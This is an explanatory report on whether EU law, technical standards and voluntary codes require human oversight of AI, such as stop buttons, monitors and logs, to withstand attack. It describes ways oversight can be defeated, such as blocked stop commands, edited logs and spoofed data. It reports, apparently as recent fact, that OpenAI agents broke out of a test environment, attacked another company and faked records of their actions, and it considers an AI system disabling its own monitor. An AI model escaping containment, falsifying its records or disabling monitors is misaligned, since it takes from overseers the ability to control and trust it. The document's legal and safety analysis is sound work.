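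The objection about bias is strong because a system can treat people unfairly without any attacker, and an institute that studies attacks may never look for the problem. The best reply is that specialised institutes can do better work, provided someone else has the job of studying fairness. Kyle named other programmes that would do this in Britain, but the American statement named none. Whoever studies fairness also needs enough access. If the security institute has agreements to test models and the fairness team has only a customer's login, the fairness team may miss a great deal.

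An agenda focused on attacks can also lead people to reject measures that work well when there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as made by AI. Watermarks look poor by security standards because a determined person can remove or evade them, but they can still help people recognise AI-generated material that nobody has tried to disguise.

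### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that industry and some AI safety organisations have weakened standards of risk by invoking speculative dangers and an arms race with China. They call this "safety revisionism", the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives.

Their standard comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought technical experts should estimate how large a risk is, while a democratic society decides how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A safety case can then be used to argue that a particular plant stays within such a limit.

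Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have written their own goals, such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the terms or giving a number. They also criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to set a target, when its purpose is to show that a system meets one. Industrial safety standards are much more definite. At the lowest of the four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list, a safety function must work at least 90 per cent of the times it is needed. An overseer who stops 80 per cent of harmful outputs would not reach even that level.

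The two also object to putting security threats ahead of safety hazards, because threats and hazards can make each other worse. JD Vance, the American vice president, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a 2025 speech that also called for reliable power plants. The two point out that safety engineering helps make such plants reliable.

They also cite reporting that Israel's military used an algorithm in Gaza that estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile-phone data. The algorithm did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Better protection against hackers would not have corrected the count.

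Khlaaf and Myers West are right that good security cannot replace an agreed limit on harm. Their case is weaker where they treat the idea that models could undermine safeguards as mere speculation. They wrote in April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, so a safety assessment that left out such conduct would now be incomplete.

Numerical limits are also harder to apply to attacks than to equipment failures, but governments could still set a limit on the harm they will accept and require developers to state how uncertain their estimates are. If an institute found that attacks on a hospital's AI system succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the institute's staff could explain what might happen to patients, but they should not decide whether that risk was acceptable.

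## Does the law require human oversight to be secured?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. These are systems the Act singles out because they could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as those that screen job applicants or diagnose patients. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. No article states that human oversight itself must withstand an attack, so a lawyer has to combine Articles 14 and 15 to conclude that a stop button needs protection.

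The conclusion is reasonable for a stop button that is part of the AI system. It is harder to defend for a hospital's separate monitoring software or for the logs. No court has ruled on it, because the duties in both articles do not start until December 2027.

### Reading Articles 14 and 15 together

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively for as long as it is in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override outputs. Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements cover much of what an overseer needs to know and be able to do, but the article does not mention attacks.

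The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with attacks but does not mention oversight. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists several types of attack, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, but none that targets the overseer or her controls.

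Article 15 can still require providers to secure human oversight. If an attacker blocks the signal from a built-in stop button, the system keeps running after the overseer has told it to stop. The attacker has altered the system's performance, so Article 15 requires the provider to guard against such attacks, to a degree appropriate to the risks.

Article 14 also supports this reading. Under it, oversight should reduce risks "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include cyber security. Oversight therefore has to work after an attack has got past some of the defences, which it can't do if the same attack also disables the overseer's controls.

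The omission of attacks from Article 14 is weak evidence that legislators meant to exclude them, because Article 15 already covers the whole system and didn't need repeating for each part. A provider's lawyer could reply that legislators added safeguards to oversight where they wanted them. For example, if a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

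The lawyer would have a better argument about the following cases, some of which fall outside the wording of Article 15:

| Attack on oversight | Do Articles 14 and 15 cover it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder blocks the built-in stop command | Probably |
| An intruder falsifies the readings on the system's own screen | Probably, if the readings count as outputs |
| An intruder breaks into separate monitoring software that the hospital bought | Doubtful, because the software may not be part of the AI system |
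| A caller tricks an overseer into revealing her password | Doubtful, because the caller exploits a person and perhaps no "system vulnerability" |
| An overseer takes a bribe | Probably not, because she has authorisation |
| The AI system disables its own monitor | Not as an attack, because the system is not a third party |

The case of separate monitoring software matters because Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both. But Article 15 protects the AI system, so a measure the hospital adds may get less protection than one the provider builds in.

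Other laws fill part of this gap. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training module on data protection, explains that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires security measures appropriate to the risk wherever an organisation processes personal data. NIS2, a directive on network security, requires member states to set security requirements for certain uses. A hospital's monitoring software would often fall under one or both. But these laws protect data and networks, so a hospital could comply with the GDPR without testing whether its stop command works.

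The case in the last row of the table became topical because OpenAI's agents practised faking the record of their own actions. Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system, and a court could treat a model that interferes with its own monitor as faulty. But the model may be working exactly as its training shaped it, which would make "fault" an odd word for its behaviour.

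### An editable log may be enough

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. For remote biometric identification, they must also show who confirmed each match.

Article 12 does not require anyone to make the logs tamper-evident or to keep a copy where an intruder can't reach it. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a company could meet that requirement with an editable file.

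Article 15 supports protecting logs less clearly than it supports protecting the stop button, because someone who deletes last month's entries has changed the evidence but not necessarily the system's use, outputs or performance. The best argument for protecting logs is that Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which a log rewritten by an intruder cannot provide. That reading is sensible, but a court would have to interpret the law more generously to accept it than to accept the argument about the stop button. Protecting logs matters for the two confirmations of a facial match, for example, because if one person has both logins, the log will show that two people agreed when only one person checked.

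### Security for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for these models and their physical infrastructure. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists theft, unauthorised access, accidental leaks and "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats to consider.

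That last phrase comes closer than anything in Articles 14 and 15 to requiring that safeguards themselves resist attack. It would cover an intruder who switched off a developer's filters, and perhaps one who disabled its monitoring. But the phrase is in a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law without creating duties. Article 55 also applies only to the model's developer, so it does not protect the controls used by a doctor who oversees a diagnostic system built on the model.

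Article 55 took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 15 unchanged. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

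| Type of system | Examples | Articles 12, 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists | Hiring, credit scoring, remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, or products in their own right | Many AI medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Factory robots | Not directly; equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the new duties take effect are also exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, can keep selling that model without meeting the duties. This could discourage improvements to oversight, because adding a separate channel for stop commands might count as a significant change, which would require the company to make the whole product comply with the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply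 by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already give equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply to certain products. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, whose own laws are supposed to adopt corresponding rules later. A passenger in a driverless taxi therefore can't rely on Article 14 to guarantee a working remote stop.

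One of the Omnibus's changes could extend the duty to resist attacks to some separate monitoring software. The new definition of a safety component includes components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. An AI program that monitors a medical device for dangerous errors could meet that definition and become a high-risk system itself, with its own duty to resist attacks. A program that did the same job without AI would not, because the Act covers only AI.

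The clearest rule may be the one for factory robots in the EU's machinery regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. An emergency stop is part of a machine's control system, so this rule is enough to show that it needs protection, without combining two articles.

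The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital parts, also requires makers to protect the integrity of "commands", which would include a command to stop. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cyber security requirements. But the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices or most cars, which are among the products for which a blocked stop command could do the most harm.

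### The draft standards

A provider can follow technical standards instead of working out what "appropriate" means. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but most will probably prefer the standard. If the standards required secure oversight, the gap in the Act would matter much less.

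The cyber security draft does not seem to close this gap. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from Europe's main standards bodies, supports Article 15 and follows its list of attacks closely. It has sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each type of attack, and on testing, including attacks by red teams, but no section on human oversight. A provider could still count the stop control among the "cybersecurity-relevant assets" that another section covers.

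The draft's scope is a bigger problem. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German standards body DIN, the draft addresses cyber security specific to AI and "not conventional cybersecurity". But many attacks on an overseer are conventional, such as stealing her password or flooding the network so that her command never arrives. A provider could carefully follow the standard on poisoned data and still leave the stop command open to anyone on the hospital's network.

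A different working group wrote the draft on human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists 7 October 2026 as the end of public consultation on that draft, almost three months after consultation on the cyber security draft closed. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the oversight draft's scope, which covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for oversight but does not mention attacks. The two groups can coordinate, but the division makes it easy for each to assume that the other has dealt with the stop button.

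A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging, as does a related international standard. Neither was final in June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). All three European drafts could still change. Adding one sentence to the oversight draft would be enough to require providers to test whether overseers can still stop the system during an attack.

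### Can the maker blame the hacker?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. To get compensation from the maker, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

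A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. Suppose an AI system controls an infusion pump, an attacker on the hospital's network blocks the nurse's stop command, and the patient gets an overdose. If the pump accepted commands from anyone on the network, a court could well find the pump defective.

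The maker could not then reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the attacker. Under the directive, a maker remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the recitals give the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. This is close to the moral position that an attacker's guilt does not excuse whoever left the product insecure. The maker can try to recover the money from the attacker, if the attacker is found.

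The maker can still argue that there was no defect, because no product is secure against every attacker and people may not be entitled to expect a pump to survive an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Most countries are also likely to let a maker escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which has been public knowledge for years. A maker also usually cannot argue that the product was safe when sold if the defect came from a missing security update it could have supplied.

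Two rules make the patient's case easier. A court must presume a defect, unless the maker proves otherwise, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. The delay to the AI Act weakens the first rule, because until August 2028 a patient can't rely on a medical device's breach of Articles 14 or 15. The patient may be able to rely on existing medical device rules instead. The second rule gives makers a reason to preserve logs, but it is unclear how courts will treat a maker that never kept any.

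Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. If a tampered model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has suffered none of these and would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The directive is therefore a stronger incentive to secure the stop button on a pump than to secure the controls a human overseer uses at a bank.

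### What the voluntary rules add

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes human oversight in its fourth principle, "enable human responsibility for AI systems". Under this principle, developers and operators should build in and maintain the means of human oversight. Where oversight is a risk control, they "shall" design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through that oversight.

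In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the whole code is voluntary. The word "verify" is useful because it implies that somebody has to check whether the stop button works, which isn't explicit in Article 14. The code doesn't specify that this check must simulate an attack, but it separately requires AI systems to withstand attacks, and organisations to control access to them and log what users do. These provisions are easier to combine than Articles 14 and 15 because they belong to one set of security measures with the same readers.

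The British government wrote the code partly as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. The resulting standard also has 13 principles and includes ways for people to monitor a system and intervene, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*.

In the United States, NIST separates the two subjects more sharply. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as different characteristics of a trustworthy system. Shutting a system down and letting people intervene appear under safety, while confidentiality, integrity and availability appear under security. This separation helps in diagnosing a biased but well-protected model, but it is a hindrance with a stop button, because a safety team may install one without the security team ever hearing of it. The framework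 tells organisations to consider the characteristics together, but leaves them to work out how safety and security are connected.

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. For weapons, the main text is a set of 11 guiding principles that countries in a UN arms convention endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and countries developing or acquiring autonomous weapons should consider safeguards, including cyber security against "hacking or data spoofing".

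Spoofing is a well-chosen example because it can defeat oversight without affecting the controls. A commander could approve a strike on a bus because false data shows a tank, even though all her controls work. The principles do not mention this connection, and the phrase "should consider" places little obligation on governments. The principles are also not a treaty, although the ordinary laws of war bind countries whether or not someone has hacked their weapons.

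### Who can enforce what

| Rule | Legal force | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly national authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding now | The European Commission |
| Product Liability Directive | Binding through national laws, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | The injured person |
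| European standards on AI oversight, security and logs | Drafts; voluntary even when final | Nobody directly |
| UK code and NIST framework | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract or another law adopts them |
| UN principles on autonomous weapons | Political commitment | Other governments, by protest |

Courts have not yet had a chance to decide whether Articles 14 and 15 together require human oversight to be secured, or how the new liability rules apply to a hacked AI system. Scholars have not settled either question. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, write that earlier work paid little attention to the Act's rules on robustness and cyber security, and they find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

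A judge would probably consider the purpose of Article 14. If an overseer's stop button fails whenever somebody attacks the system, it fails when people are most likely to need it, and a provider would struggle to persuade the judge that this was "effective" oversight. A provider would do better to protect the button now than to rely on that argument, because giving the stop command its own channel during design will be much cheaper than adding one after a ruling, when thousands of clinics already use the product.
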